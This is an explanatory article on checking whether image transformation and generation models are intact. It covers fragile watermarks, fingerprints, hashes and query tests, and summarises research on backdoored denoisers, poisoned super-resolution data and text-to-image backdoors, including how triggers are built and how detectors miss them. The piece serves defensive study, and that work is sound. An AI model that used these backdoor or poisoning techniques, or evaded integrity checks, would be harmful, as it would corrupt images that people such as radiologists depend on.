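# Integrity Verification of Image Transformation and Generation Models

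## What it means for an image model to be intact

An image model has integrity if the network in use is exactly the one its maker or maintainer approved, and integrity verification checks that this is so. These models are neural networks, long chains of units that each multiply their inputs by numbers called weights, add the results and pass the sum through a fixed function. Training sets the weights, which determine what the network does. Anyone who can change the weights can change the images the network produces, often in ways a viewer would not notice.

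An image transformation model takes an image and returns an altered image or a per-pixel map. Denoisers remove grain, super-resolution networks add detail to a low-resolution picture, and segmentation networks label every pixel. *A review of image processing and analysis of computed tomography images* (Anderson, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) gives "organ", "bone" and "tumour" as example labels. An image generation model makes a new image from noise, text or another image. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and use a denoising network to remove it step by step. The public mostly uses generators through online services that turn a written prompt into a picture. Transformation models run less visibly, inside phone cameras, photo editors and hospital scanners.

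According to *Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors*, the major manufacturers now sell scanners with deep learning reconstruction, in which a network trained on high-quality images builds the picture from raw signals. This reduces noise and lets hospitals use a lower radiation dose in computed tomography (CT) and shorter scans in magnetic resonance imaging. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026 on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI devices, 1,230 of them in radiology. Grouped differently, the list includes 399 authorisations for imaging systems such as CT and ultrasound machines, where the AI typically helps with tasks like reconstruction and noise reduction and doesn't make a diagnosis. Alshahrani suggests that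 staff may be less aware of AI inside a scanner than of separate software, though nobody has studied this directly. If someone altered the network to smooth away a small nodule, the radiologist would still see what looks like a clean scan. Researchers have measured the harm that a backdoored denoising network can do.

### Ownership, quality and provenance are different questions

Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, describe model integrity as the assurance that a trained model runs as its designers intended, without unexpected tampering. Integrity is easy to confuse with ownership because researchers plant marks in models to verify both. An ownership check is meant to show where a suspicious copy came from, even if the thief has altered it. *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting* (2026), for example, presents a tool meant to recognise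 an image generator even after further training, compression or the removal of 5% or 10% of its weights. The tool would not work as an integrity check, because it would pass a model altered in these ways. Some researchers still conflate the two. Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks*, write that a passed check verifies the "ownership" of the model, although they designed their mark to reveal alteration.

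An intact model can also be a bad one. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025 and found three with an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission. A hospital that verifies every bit of its denoiser knows that it runs the cleared version, including any faults that version has. An unauthorised change breaks integrity even if it sharpens the images. Ordinary quality tests will not find a well-made backdoor, because it does not affect ordinary images.

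An image's provenance is its recorded or detectable origin and history. Some services mark each image they generate so that others can trace it. This mark is poor evidence of whether the generator is intact. If a separate step adds the mark after the network has finished, an altered network's images get the same mark.

### Who alters a model, and how

The supplier is whoever passes the model on, which may be the original maker, a firm that builds it into a product, or a stranger who uploads a converted copy to a public site. A supplier can change the model before the user receives it, so the user has no earlier version to compare it with. The host runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. It has a reason to secretly substitute a smaller model, which costs less to run, and it sees every query, including those a customer sends as tests. An intruder gains unauthorized access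 to the disk or memory that holds the model. The maintainer is authorized to change the model but damages it by accident, for example by installing the wrong file or retraining it on bad data.

| Change | What happens to the model | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training shifts the weights | New tasks or styles; also a way to plant a backdoor |
| Pruning | Weights that matter little become zero | A smaller or faster model |
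| Quantisation | Weights lose precision, for example from 32 bits to 16 or 8 | Less memory, lower cost |
| Planted backdoor | The network learns a hidden response to a special input | Attack, or an owner's watermark |
| Flipped bits | Single binary digits change in memory | Hardware fault or attack |
| Substitution | A different model answers in place of the approved one | Saving money, or a mistake |
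| Changes outside the weights | Prompts, filters or settings change around the same network | Steering or restricting the output |

Gao and colleagues illustrate backdoors with a known attack on a network that reads traffic signs. The network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign had a small added pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. A single flipped bit can also change a stored number drastically. When 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit number, for example, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Researchers have published a search method for finding the bits that do the most damage.

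The last row of the table is a borderline case. A host may add words to the user's prompt, remove a safety filter, or resize a scan before the network receives it. The user then gets different pictures even though every weight is as the maker approved. Strictly, the model is intact but the service is not, and a check on the weights alone would pass.

An authorised update, such as retraining, can change a model's weights in exactly the same way as an attack. Measuring the change can't establish who authorised it, so that has to be checked against records. Regulators already plan for legitimate changes. Alshahrani points to FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024 and updated in August 2025, on change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future modifications in advance. A test that reacts to any change will raise an alarm after every legitimate update, and staff will learn to ignore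 it unless the maintainer issues a new reference with each release and the user knows which release to expect. Old references are also a danger, because a host still running last year's version, with a fault the maintainer has since fixed, will pass a check against last year's reference.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and access

A model watermark is a response or a pattern of weights that someone deliberately plants in the model. Many watermarks work like backdoors. The owner trains the model to give a set response to a secret trigger and later checks whether it still does. A robust watermark should survive modification so that an owner can prove ownership of a copied model, while a fragile watermark should break when anyone modifies the model. Robinette and colleagues compare a robust watermark to a strong lock and a fragile one to an alarm.

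A thief wants to remove a robust watermark, whereas someone tampering with a model wants its fragile watermark to survive, because a working watermark suggests to the user that the model is unaltered. Sensitivity to weight changes is therefore a defect in a robust watermark but the purpose of a fragile one. *Cert-LAS* (2026), which deals with ownership marks in text-to-image models, treats this sensitivity as a weakness because perturbing the weights can corrupt the planted response.

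The semi-fragile watermark lies between them. Gao and colleagues describe one for classifiers that survives pruning and quantisation but reacts to attacks such as backdoors. This suits a user who doesn't mind compression. However, it distinguishes changes by type, not by whether they were permitted, so a host could quietly compress a model that the customer had paid to use at full precision and still pass the check.

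Planting a mark by training changes the weights, so the maker has to approve the marked version and treat it as the original from then on. A fingerprint avoids this because the tester leaves the model unchanged, finds inputs on which it already behaves distinctively, and records the answers. Some fingerprints are meant to recognise a model even after it has been altered; *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) includes tests against quantisation and pruning for that reason. Others use inputs chosen so that the slightest change to the model changes its answers. Gao and colleagues call both these sensitive fingerprints and the planted kind "fragile model watermarks", which can confuse newcomers to the papers.

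A tester's options depend on their access to the model. White-box access includes the weights. Black-box access allows only sending inputs and seeing outputs, and is normally all that a customer of an online service has. Robinette and colleagues point out that watermarks in the weights are of no use to that customer. Designing a test may require different access from running it. For example, a maker can use the weights to find good test inputs, and a customer can then run the test through queries alone.

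### Why a file hash is not enough

Anyone who holds the model file can check it with an older and simpler method, a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file that matches. Flipping one bit among billions gives a completely different string. The maker publishes the hash, and the user computes it from the downloaded file and compares the two. Gao and colleagues accept that white-box watermarks need a better comparison with cryptographic methods like this one, and look for the watermarks' advantage in speed or in extra functions, such as locating and repairing damage.

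Checking a model file against its maker's published hash has gaps. The user must be sure that the hash really came from the maker, which a digital signature can confirm. Editing a comment in the file changes the hash but not the network's behaviour. Missing a real change is worse, and this can happen with LoRA, a technique many people use to fine-tune image generators. LoRA can keep its extra weights in a small separate file, and loading that file alongside the original changes the pictures without changing the original's hash. A hash of the file on disk also can't detect bits that flip in memory afterwards.

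Someone who uses the model over the internet has no file to hash, and a dishonest host asked for the hash can send back the published one while running a different model. Hashing the returned images doesn't work either, because chips round differently and services compress what they send, so an image from the correct model may differ slightly from the expected one. The tester therefore has to set a numerical threshold for how close two images must be to count as a match.

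### Measuring how closely two images agree

A strip of four grey pixels has the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A second strip is the same except that every pixel is 0.1 brighter.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between matching pixels. Here each difference is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the MSE is 0.01. Identical images have an MSE of 0.

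Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE in decibels, and a higher PSNR means the images are closer. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), which for the two strips is 10 log₁₀(100), or 20 dB. Cutting the MSE to a tenth adds 10 dB.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and runs from −1 to 1. With μ for the mean of each image, σ² for its variance and σ₁₂ for the covariance between them, the formula is

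SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on this pixel scale, that prevent division by zero. The strips have means of 0.5 and 0.6, and both variances and the covariance are 0.05. The contrast and structure part comes to exactly 1, the brightness part to 0.6001/0.6101, and the SSIM to 0.984. (Software normally computes SSIM in small windows across the picture and averages the results.)

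Normalised cross-correlation (NCC) does not depend on overall brightness. It subtracts each image's own mean, multiplies the remainders pixel by pixel, adds the products and divides the sum by Nσ₁σ₂, where N is the number of pixels. In both strips the remainders are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their products add up to 0.20, the divisor is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, and the NCC is 1. Robinette and colleagues, who use NCC to decide whether a watermark is present, say that a value of 1 means the two images are the same. As the strips show, it means they are the same up to brightness and contrast. An image with one value throughout has a standard deviation of zero, so its NCC is undefined.

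Two further changes to the first strip show how the measures part company.

| Change to the strip | MSE | PSNR | SSIM | NCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 0.1 brighter | 0.01 | 20.0 dB | 0.984 | 1.00 |
| First two pixels swapped | 0.02 | 17.0 dB | 0.802 | 0.80 |
| Light and dark inverted | 0.20 | 7.0 dB | −0.982 | −1.00 |

Averages over a whole picture can also hide a small local change. Suppose an altered denoiser produces an image of 128 by 128 pixels that is exactly right except for a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, where each pixel is wrong by 0.3, enough to erase a faint spot. The MSE is 0.00055 and the PSNR is 32.6 dB. One of the unaltered networks that Robinette and colleagues trained to reproduce photographs of that size averaged 34.6 dB in normal operation, only 2 dB higher.

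## A backdoored denoising network

In *I2I Backdoor* (2024, revised November 2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues trained denoising networks that clean ordinary photographs normally but output a picture the attacker chose when the input contains a faint added pattern. They describe their work as the first comprehensive study of backdoors in image transformation models, which they call image-to-image networks.

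The attacker in this scenario is a supplier who controls a network's training and training data, then offers the network for download. The user tries the network on some images, finds that it works and puts it into service. The attacker then only has to send the network an image containing the trigger to set off the backdoor, for example by uploading a photograph to a website that denoises its users' pictures.

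### Two tasks in one network

Papers on backdoors call an input without the trigger "clean", even if it is a noisy photograph. The supplier wants the network F to return the correctly denoised image Yₙ for a clean input Xₙ, and a target image Y_b, chosen in advance, for an input X_b with the trigger. That is, F(Xₙ) = Yₙ and F(X_b) = Y_b.

This is harder than planting a backdoor in a classifier, where the attacker only has to change one label. For a 128 by 128 pixel colour image, a denoiser outputs 49,152 numbers, all of which should match the target. The target is also unrelated to the input, whereas denoising keeps the input's content and removes the noise, so the two tasks pull the model's weights in different directions during training. When Jiang and colleagues gave the backdoor task more weight, the quality of ordinary outputs dropped sharply and the backdoor hardly became more effective.

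They eased the conflict in two ways. First, they computed a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) to use as the trigger. A UAP is a single pattern that disrupts a network's output on almost any image, and this one changes each pixel by at most 15 of the 255 brightness levels. Because the network already reacts strongly to this pattern, training it to give a new response is probably easier than with an arbitrary mark. Second, they borrowed methods for training one network on several tasks. One of these, PCGrad, compares at every training step the weight changes that would help each task. If the backdoor's change would undo progress on denoising, PCGrad removes the conflicting part and keeps the rest.

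### Ordinary images come out as before

Jiang and colleagues tested denoising and super-resolution with five network designs: DPIR, SCUNet, MPRNet, MIRNet and ESRGAN. They compared their UAP with six triggers from earlier attacks on classifiers, including a small patch, a colour shift and a photo filter. They gave each backdoored network two scores, both based on structural similarity (SSIM). Quality is the SSIM between the network's output for a clean input and the correct image, and target match is the SSIM between its output for a triggered input and the attacker's image. The table gives their results for the UAP with PCGrad.

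| Network | Task | Quality, clean network | Quality, backdoored network | Target match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | Denoising | 0.8936 | 0.8939 | 0.9991 |
| SCUNet | Denoising | 0.8839 | 0.8753 | 0.9986 |
| MPRNet | Denoising | 0.9081 | 0.9151 | 0.9995 |
| MIRNet | Denoising | 0.9172 | 0.9060 | 0.9994 |
| ESRGAN | Denoising | 0.9112 | 0.9086 | 0.9992 |
| DPIR | Super-resolution | 0.8381 | 0.8201 | 0.9862 |
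| SCUNet | Super-resolution | 0.8492 | 0.8357 | 0.8750 |
| MPRNet | Super-resolution | 0.8737 | 0.8719 | 0.9879 |
| MIRNet | Super-resolution | 0.8673 | 0.8692 | 0.9949 |
| ESRGAN | Super-resolution | 0.8650 | 0.8728 | 0.9969 |

The backdoored network scored slightly higher than the clean one in four of the ten rows. The largest loss was 0.018, for DPIR on super-resolution. The attack was also weaker on super-resolution, most clearly with SCUNet.

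Cruder attacks were easier to notice. With a patch as the trigger and the same training method, DPIR reproduced the target almost perfectly, but its denoising quality fell from 0.8936 to 0.7372. ESRGAN's fell from 0.9112 to 0.4988. A user who ran an ordinary benchmark would have rejected both networks, so quality tests catch some backdoors. They miss the well-made ones because those reduce quality on ordinary images too little to be noticed.

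Jiang and colleagues did find a small loss when they repeated the experiment with LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a separate, already trained network extracts from them. A lower LPIPS means that the images look more alike. All ten backdoored networks scored about 2% to 6% worse than their clean counterparts. Someone with a clean copy of the network might notice this gap, but they could compare the weights directly instead. Someone without a clean copy can't tell the gap from the normal variation between training runs.

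Inspecting the inputs is not much easier. The least noticeable trigger, as measured by LPIPS, was the patch, a block of 16 by 16 pixels in the corner of a 128-by-128 image. Jiang and colleagues suggest that LPIPS is less sensitive to small local changes. They also tried reducing the number of brightness levels in the inputs and compressing them, but neither method removed the backdoor without degrading image quality too much. The backdoor also still worked after further training on clean images.

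Many established defences look for suspicious labels, but a denoiser doesn't produce labels. Jiang and colleagues adapted one of these defences, STRIP, which blends a suspect image with many clean images and checks whether the outputs remain unusually similar. With 400 clean images, the scores for triggered and clean inputs were nearly indistinguishable. The blending destroyed the faint trigger, so the backdoor did not activate during the test.

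### A normal-looking picture that misleads the next program

A person who asks for a denoised photograph and receives an unrelated picture will notice at once. Jiang and colleagues therefore also built a less noticeable version for systems in which a second program reads the denoised image. The target in this version is the correct denoised picture plus a faint second pattern. The picture looks normal to a person, but the pattern causes classifiers or object detectors to make mistakes.

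The attacker doesn't need access to that second program. For the classification test, Jiang and colleagues computed the pattern on ResNet152 and tried it on three other image classifiers, ResNet50, VGG19 and MobileNetV2. Depending on the denoiser and classifier, the attack succeeded on 72% to 86% of triggered images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On clean images, replacing the clean denoiser with the backdoored one lowered the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

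They also tested object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the things in a picture. Here the pattern was meant to make the detector report objects that were not there, and it succeeded in 68% to 87% of cases. The detectors' usual score on clean images, mean average precision, changed by less than four points and sometimes improved.

In the classification test, an attack counted as successful if the classifier gave any answer other than the one for the noise-free original. The attacker did not have to choose which wrong answer it gave. Even with a clean denoiser, ResNet50 was wrong about 28% of the time. Jiang and colleagues do not report what happens when triggered images pass through a clean denoiser, so the backdoor may not have caused some of the errors. The tests used everyday photographs, not medical scans.

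Adversarial training, in which developers train the second program on deliberately disturbed images, cut the attack's success rates to between 36% and 46% for classifiers and between 45% and 60% for detectors. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about three points. The attack did not alter the classifiers or detectors, so each would pass its own integrity check. The backdoor is in the denoising network, which processes the images first and which staff may think of as mere preparation.

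### When the maker doesn't know

*BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) assumes a weaker attacker than a supplier who controls training. This attacker only publishes a dataset, which an honest developer downloads and uses to train a super-resolution network. Each training pair contains a low-resolution picture and the high-resolution picture that the network should produce from it. The attacker poisons some pairs by adding a trigger to the low-resolution picture and changing the high-resolution one.

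If the attacker replaces the second picture with an unrelated target, anyone who looks through the data can spot it. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, such replacements had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of only 5.25 dB against the originals and an SSIM of 0.10. BadSR instead changes the high-resolution picture slightly, so that the features a neural network extracts from it are similar to those of the target. With this method, the figures rose to 28.97 dB and 0.69. Guo and colleagues call the poisoned pictures almost identical to the originals, but at an SSIM of 0.69, a careful side-by-side comparison could still reveal differences.

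With a tenth of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 81% to 90% of cases across five super-resolution networks and three test sets. The standard of success is looser than in the denoising study, because a separate classifier, which was right 92% of the time, judged only whether the target's features were present. The networks did not reproduce the whole target image. Their outputs still misled later programs, with success rates of 67% to 79% against classifiers and 62% to 70% against object detectors.

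The PSNR on clean images fell by at most 0.19 dB. The accuracy of classifiers that used those images fell more noticeably, by 1.4 to 4.3 points. A developer might therefore learn more from testing the whole chain of programs than from measuring image quality alone, but would still need an unpoisoned network for comparison.

Some super-resolution networks take a second input, a sharp reference picture from which they copy texture. In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the trigger in the reference, which users have less reason to inspect because it does not appear in the result. They poisoned 20% of the training data, again without controlling the training. On one network, MASA-SR, with a photo filter as the trigger, triggered outputs closely matched the target, with an SSIM of 0.955 on the main test set, while PSNR on clean images fell from 25.85 to 25.02 dB.

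The same approach largely failed on a second network, TTSR. None of the six triggers Yang and colleagues tried gave an SSIM above 0.40 with the target, yet clean PSNR on the same test set fell by 1.7 to 2.6 dB. A colour-shift trigger also failed on MASA-SR, possibly because that network's training already varies colours at random. An attacker who poisons data without knowing which network the victim will train can therefore make the model visibly worse without creating a working backdoor.

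### Backdoors in text-to-image models

In a text-to-image diffusion model, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which a denoising network uses to guide how it removes noise. Cross-attention layers link the words to regions of the image. An attacker can plant a backdoor in any of these parts.

*Awakening the Hydra* (2026), a paper on planting several backdoors in one model, describes three attacks. Rickrolling, an early one, retrains the text encoder so that a prompt containing the trigger gives the same numbers as a different prompt chosen by the attacker. Swapping in this encoder changes the pictures without changing the denoising network. BadT2I plants the link between trigger and image in the denoising process. EvilEdit calculates a direct change to some of the weights in the cross-attention layers, so it needs no training or training data.

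The triggers can be hard to see or ordinary. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests a defence against triggers that include an invisible character, a Cyrillic letter that looks like the Latin "o", and everyday phrases such as "beautiful cat" and "cool car". According to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), early research showed mainly that such attacks were possible, and later work has made them need fewer resources and harder to notice. The attacker can change an object, a style or a detail and leave the rest of the picture as the user asked.

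Much of this research used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older downloadable generator with a single text encoder. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) tests an attack on Stable Diffusion 3, which has several text encoders, and compares how well the attack works on each. A hash or signature therefore has to cover every part of the model. A user who checks only the denoising network, usually the largest file, would miss a replaced text encoder.

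### Looking for a backdoor from outside

Customers of an online image service can't inspect the model's weights, but they can compare each picture with the prompt that produced it. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that automates this comparison. It relies on the observation that backdoored pictures depart from the prompt in some particular way, and that the departure persists when the rest of the prompt changes.

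BlackMirror uses a language model to list the objects in a prompt and a vision-language model to list those in the generated picture. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog and an umbrella, and the picture shows a cat, an umbrella and a tree. The umbrella appears in both lists, so BlackMirror treats it as safe. The detector treats the cat and the tree as suspicious because they are new, and the dog because it is missing.

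Image generators often add or omit objects even without a backdoor. In a second stage, BlackMirror therefore removes safe objects such as the umbrella from the prompt, which should leave any trigger in place, and has the service generate several new pictures. It then uses the vision-language model to check each suspicious object and averages, over the pictures, the model's confidence that an added object is present or that a missing one is absent. The detector flags the prompt if the highest average exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.999. In the example, the tree would probably disappear from some of the new pictures, while a planted cat would keep appearing. BlackMirror runs similar checks in parallel for added patches and styles.

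Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror on eight attack settings with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each pair of original and target, they used 200 prompts, half with a trigger. On average, the detector caught 95.4% of the triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 15.1% of the ordinary ones. Without its second stage, it would have flagged 93.1% of the ordinary prompts. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 89.5 out of 100.

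UFID, the only earlier detector that worked without access to the model, scored 72.3. It checks whether pictures stay nearly identical as the prompt changes, so it works well on attacks that always produce one fixed image. On one such attack it beat BlackMirror, with an F1 of 90.9 to 80.0. It did worse on attacks that replace an object or add a patch but let the rest of the picture vary.

A false alarm rate of 15% matters more in practice than in this test, because hardly any real prompts contain a trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 did, a service that checked every prompt would get about 1,500 false alarms for each real case. Each check also requires extra pictures, and Li and colleagues chose five as a compromise between accuracy and time. The detector will also miss any change that the vision-language model can't recognise.

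BlackMirror also can detect a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. A service can use it to flag requests that have probably set off a backdoor, but a customer who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to show that the model has none. It doesn't test integrity either, because it wouldn't detect that the host had replaced the approved model with a cheaper one that had no backdoor.

### Integrity depends on the starting point

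Integrity checks need no knowledge of the trigger, because they compare the model with an earlier reference. If an intruder adds a backdoor to an approved denoiser, a sensitive enough check will detect the change even if the denoised pictures look perfect. But the model will pass the check if the backdoor predates the reference.

In the scenario of Jiang and colleagues, the supplier can publish the correct hash of the backdoored network, so every user who downloads the file will find that it matches. A digital signature would add only proof that the file came from that supplier. A user who distrusts the supplier could record the network's outputs on arrival and check each month that it still produces them, but this would reveal only changes made after the download.

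Data poisoning makes the problem worse because it requires no dishonesty from the maker. A developer who unknowingly trains on a poisoned dataset will test the network, approve it and issue a reference for it in good faith. The network then counts as intact, because integrity is defined as agreement with the approved version.

Confidence in the original network has to come from other evidence, such as records of who trained it and on what data, or a search for backdoors before approval. Backdoors are hard to find in image transformation models. Guo and colleagues note that little research exists on backdoor defences for super-resolution. Both they and Jiang and colleagues tried methods borrowed from work on classifiers, which mostly failed.

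## Query tests for altered image classifiers

A customer who can only send images to a network may still be able to detect whether someone has changed it since its maker approved it. Researchers first developed these tests for classifiers, which give each image one label from a fixed list. The tester checks whether the returned label matches the one recorded from the approved network, so the test needs no similarity threshold. But a label carries little information, and a classifier can change substantially and still label almost every ordinary photograph as before.

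*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) introduced the first test of this kind. A customer trains a classifier, keeps a copy and uploads the original to a cloud host. An intruder may later plant a backdoor in it, or the host may compress it to save money. The customer could send ordinary photographs and compare the host's labels with those of the saved copy, but that takes many queries. One experiment used a traffic sign classifier retrained to misread stop signs. A tester needed 83 ordinary images to reduce the chance of missing this change to 1%, so each image had only about a 5% chance of revealing it. With specially prepared images, called sensitive samples, the tester needed two.

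### Inputs that react to the weights

A sensitive sample is an image for which the network's output changes as much as possible when its weights change. Write fᵢ(W, x) for the network's i-th output, where W is the list of weights and x the image. If someone adds a small change Δw to the weights, a first-order expansion gives

fᵢ(W + Δw, x) ≈ fᵢ(W, x) + (∂fᵢ/∂W)ᵀ Δw

The gradient ∂fᵢ/∂W gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The expansion leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the change in the weights, so it is accurate only for small changes.

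The tester has to choose x without knowing Δw. He and colleagues therefore look for the image with the largest gradient, adding up the squared length over all the outputs:

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

They treat the change in the output as proportional to this sensitivity. That is true on average if Δw points in a random direction. If each weight shifts independently by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared change in output i is σ² times the squared length of its gradient. But an attacker who knew the test images could look for a Δw at right angles to all their gradients, which would leave the outputs unchanged to first order.

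In a network with two weights and one output, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, brighter inputs are more sensitive because the gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself, (x₁, x₂). For the input (0.2, 0.1), the sensitivity is 0.05, and raising w₁ by 0.1 moves the output by 0.02. For (1, 1), the sensitivity is 2, and the same change moves the output by 0.1. In *VerIDeep*, a longer version of their paper, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) describe a similar result for a one-layer face recogniser, where their procedure brightened the images and pushed many pixels to the maximum value.

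The procedure starts from an ordinary photograph. At each step, it uses the saved copy's weights to calculate how S would respond to a change in each pixel, moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises S, and clips pixel values to the range 0 to 255. It stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image has drifted too far from the original. This limit on drift keeps the image looking natural, so the host is less likely to recognise it as a test.

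### Choosing a set of test images

One image cannot test every weight. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so for any given image, some neurons output zero. The next layer multiplies that zero by the neuron's outgoing weights, and the product is zero whatever those weights are. An attacker could therefore change those weights without changing the network's answer for that image.

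He et al. generate several hundred candidate images and choose a few that activate different neurons. They first take the image that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In an example with a face recognition network, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80%. Changes to weights leading out of the other 800 neurons could still go unnoticed.

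Using several images helps even if each one alone is unlikely to reveal a change. If each image has a 0.3 chance of revealing a change, and the chances are independent, a set of ten misses it with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, and catches it with probability of about 0.97. But if the classifier's outputs on all ten images are sensitive to the same weights, the chances aren't independent, and ten images may do little better than one.

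The table gives the percentage of trials in which He and colleagues missed a change when the host returned only the most likely label.

| Change to the network | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
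| Weights cut from 32 bits to 8 | 48.93 | 15.56 | 4.72 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

Compression was the hardest change to detect, because the attackers in this test retrained the smaller network to keep its accuracy. Even so, testing with five images missed it less than 1% of the time. Choosing images that cover different neurons worked better than using five independent images with the same individual miss rate, which would have missed it 2.8% of the time.

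The test is easier when the host returns more than one label. In the longer paper, a single image revealed the compressed network in about half the trials when the host returned only the top label, and in all of them when it returned the top three labels in order.

An attacker might also generate sensitive samples and train the altered network to answer them correctly. When He et al. tried this with the first stop-sign attack, the altered network became easier to detect because the extra training had moved it further from the original. The miss rate for one of the customer's own images fell from 12.26% to 4.82%.

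He et al. calculated sensitivity only for the last layer's weights, reasoning that all the attacks known at the time changed that layer. They also assumed that the same network always gives the same answer, and so guaranteed that an unaltered network never fails the test. But if an image is chosen because tiny changes in the weights alter the network's answer to it, differences in rounding between the host's chips and the customer's may alter the answer too. After each authorised update, the customer has to make new images.

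### Training triggers to sit near a decision boundary

The gradient measures how much a network's numerical outputs change, but a customer who sees only labels cannot detect a change until the label switches. Labels switch at a decision boundary, where two or more labels are equally likely, so later methods targeted the boundary directly.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, changed the classifier itself to get test images there. The maker uses a secret key to generate triggers that look like random noise and gives each one an arbitrary label, going through the list of classes in turn. The maker then alternates between two kinds of training. The first uses the triggers together with a tenth of the ordinary training images, which teaches the network the arbitrary labels without spoiling its normal work. The second uses only the triggers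 and minimises

L = L_cla + α · Var(p)

L_cla is the usual classification loss, which falls as the intended label becomes more probable. Var(p) is the variance of the network's class probabilities, which is smallest when they are all equal. The weight α balances the two terms.

Together, the two terms make the intended label only slightly more probable than the others. With ten classes, a confident network might give the intended label a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, for a variance of 0.0729. If the intended label has 0.109 and the others 0.099 each, the variance is 0.000009. The network outputs the same label in both cases, but in the second a slight change to the weights can change that label. Training stops when the network labels every trigger as intended and its accuracy on ordinary images is high enough. Training on the same triggers without the variance term produces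 a robust watermark.

If a network mislabels even one trigger, someone has changed it. Zhu and colleagues tested this by retraining marked networks on several sets of data. In one attack on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they added only 75 poisoned images to the original 50,000. The share of correctly labelled triggers fell quickly. It fell more slowly when they continued training on the original data. The test therefore also detects harmless retraining, although the speed of the fall gives some hint of how different the new data were.

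Planting the mark also lowers accuracy somewhat. Zhu and colleagues put the loss at under 0.3 percentage points. In *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022) repeated the method on CIFAR-10 and measured a fall from 91.2% to 90.3%.

Yin and colleagues avoided this loss by leaving the classifier unchanged and training a second network to generate the triggers, using much the same two terms. For one trigger, the classifier gave five of the ten classes probabilities between 0.18 and 0.22. How easily the triggers changed label depended heavily on the weight of the variance term. With a weight of 1, fine-tuning the classifier's last layer did not change the label of any trigger. With a weight of 100, an average of 44% of the triggers for the smallest network changed label, and with a weight of 800, 74% did.

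A tester can also deliberately make a mark less sensitive. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues did this to build the semi-fragile watermark in *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*. Gao and colleagues explain that its loss has one term that favours the intended label and another that makes the network's raw scores for the test image resemble those for an ordinary image of the same class. The second term moves the test image away from the decision boundary, so a small disturbance such as pruning no longer changes its label. Robinette and colleagues later applied planted triggers to networks that output images.

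### Letting users check a host they don't trust

A customer who rents access to someone else's classifier has no copy from which to make test images. If the host supplies them, it can choose images that its altered network still classifies correctly. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) has an independent server that holds the approved model make the test images instead. Customers buy a handful of images with the correct labels from the server, send the images to the host and compare its answers with the labels. Each image is for one customer and a limited time, so that the host can't collect old images and memorise the answers.

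The server needs a large supply of images that look like normal queries. It makes them with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. Changing the code alters features of the picture, such as its shape or texture, and doesn't simply add specks to the pixels. PublicCheck works in four steps:

1. It encodes an ordinary image and looks for the smallest change to the code that makes the classifier give the rebuilt picture a different label.
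2. It draws many random changes of about that size, so that the rebuilt pictures fall on both sides of the decision boundary.
3. It discards pictures that look too different from ordinary examples of the same class, as measured by LPIPS.
4. It picks at random from the rest and records the approved model's labels.

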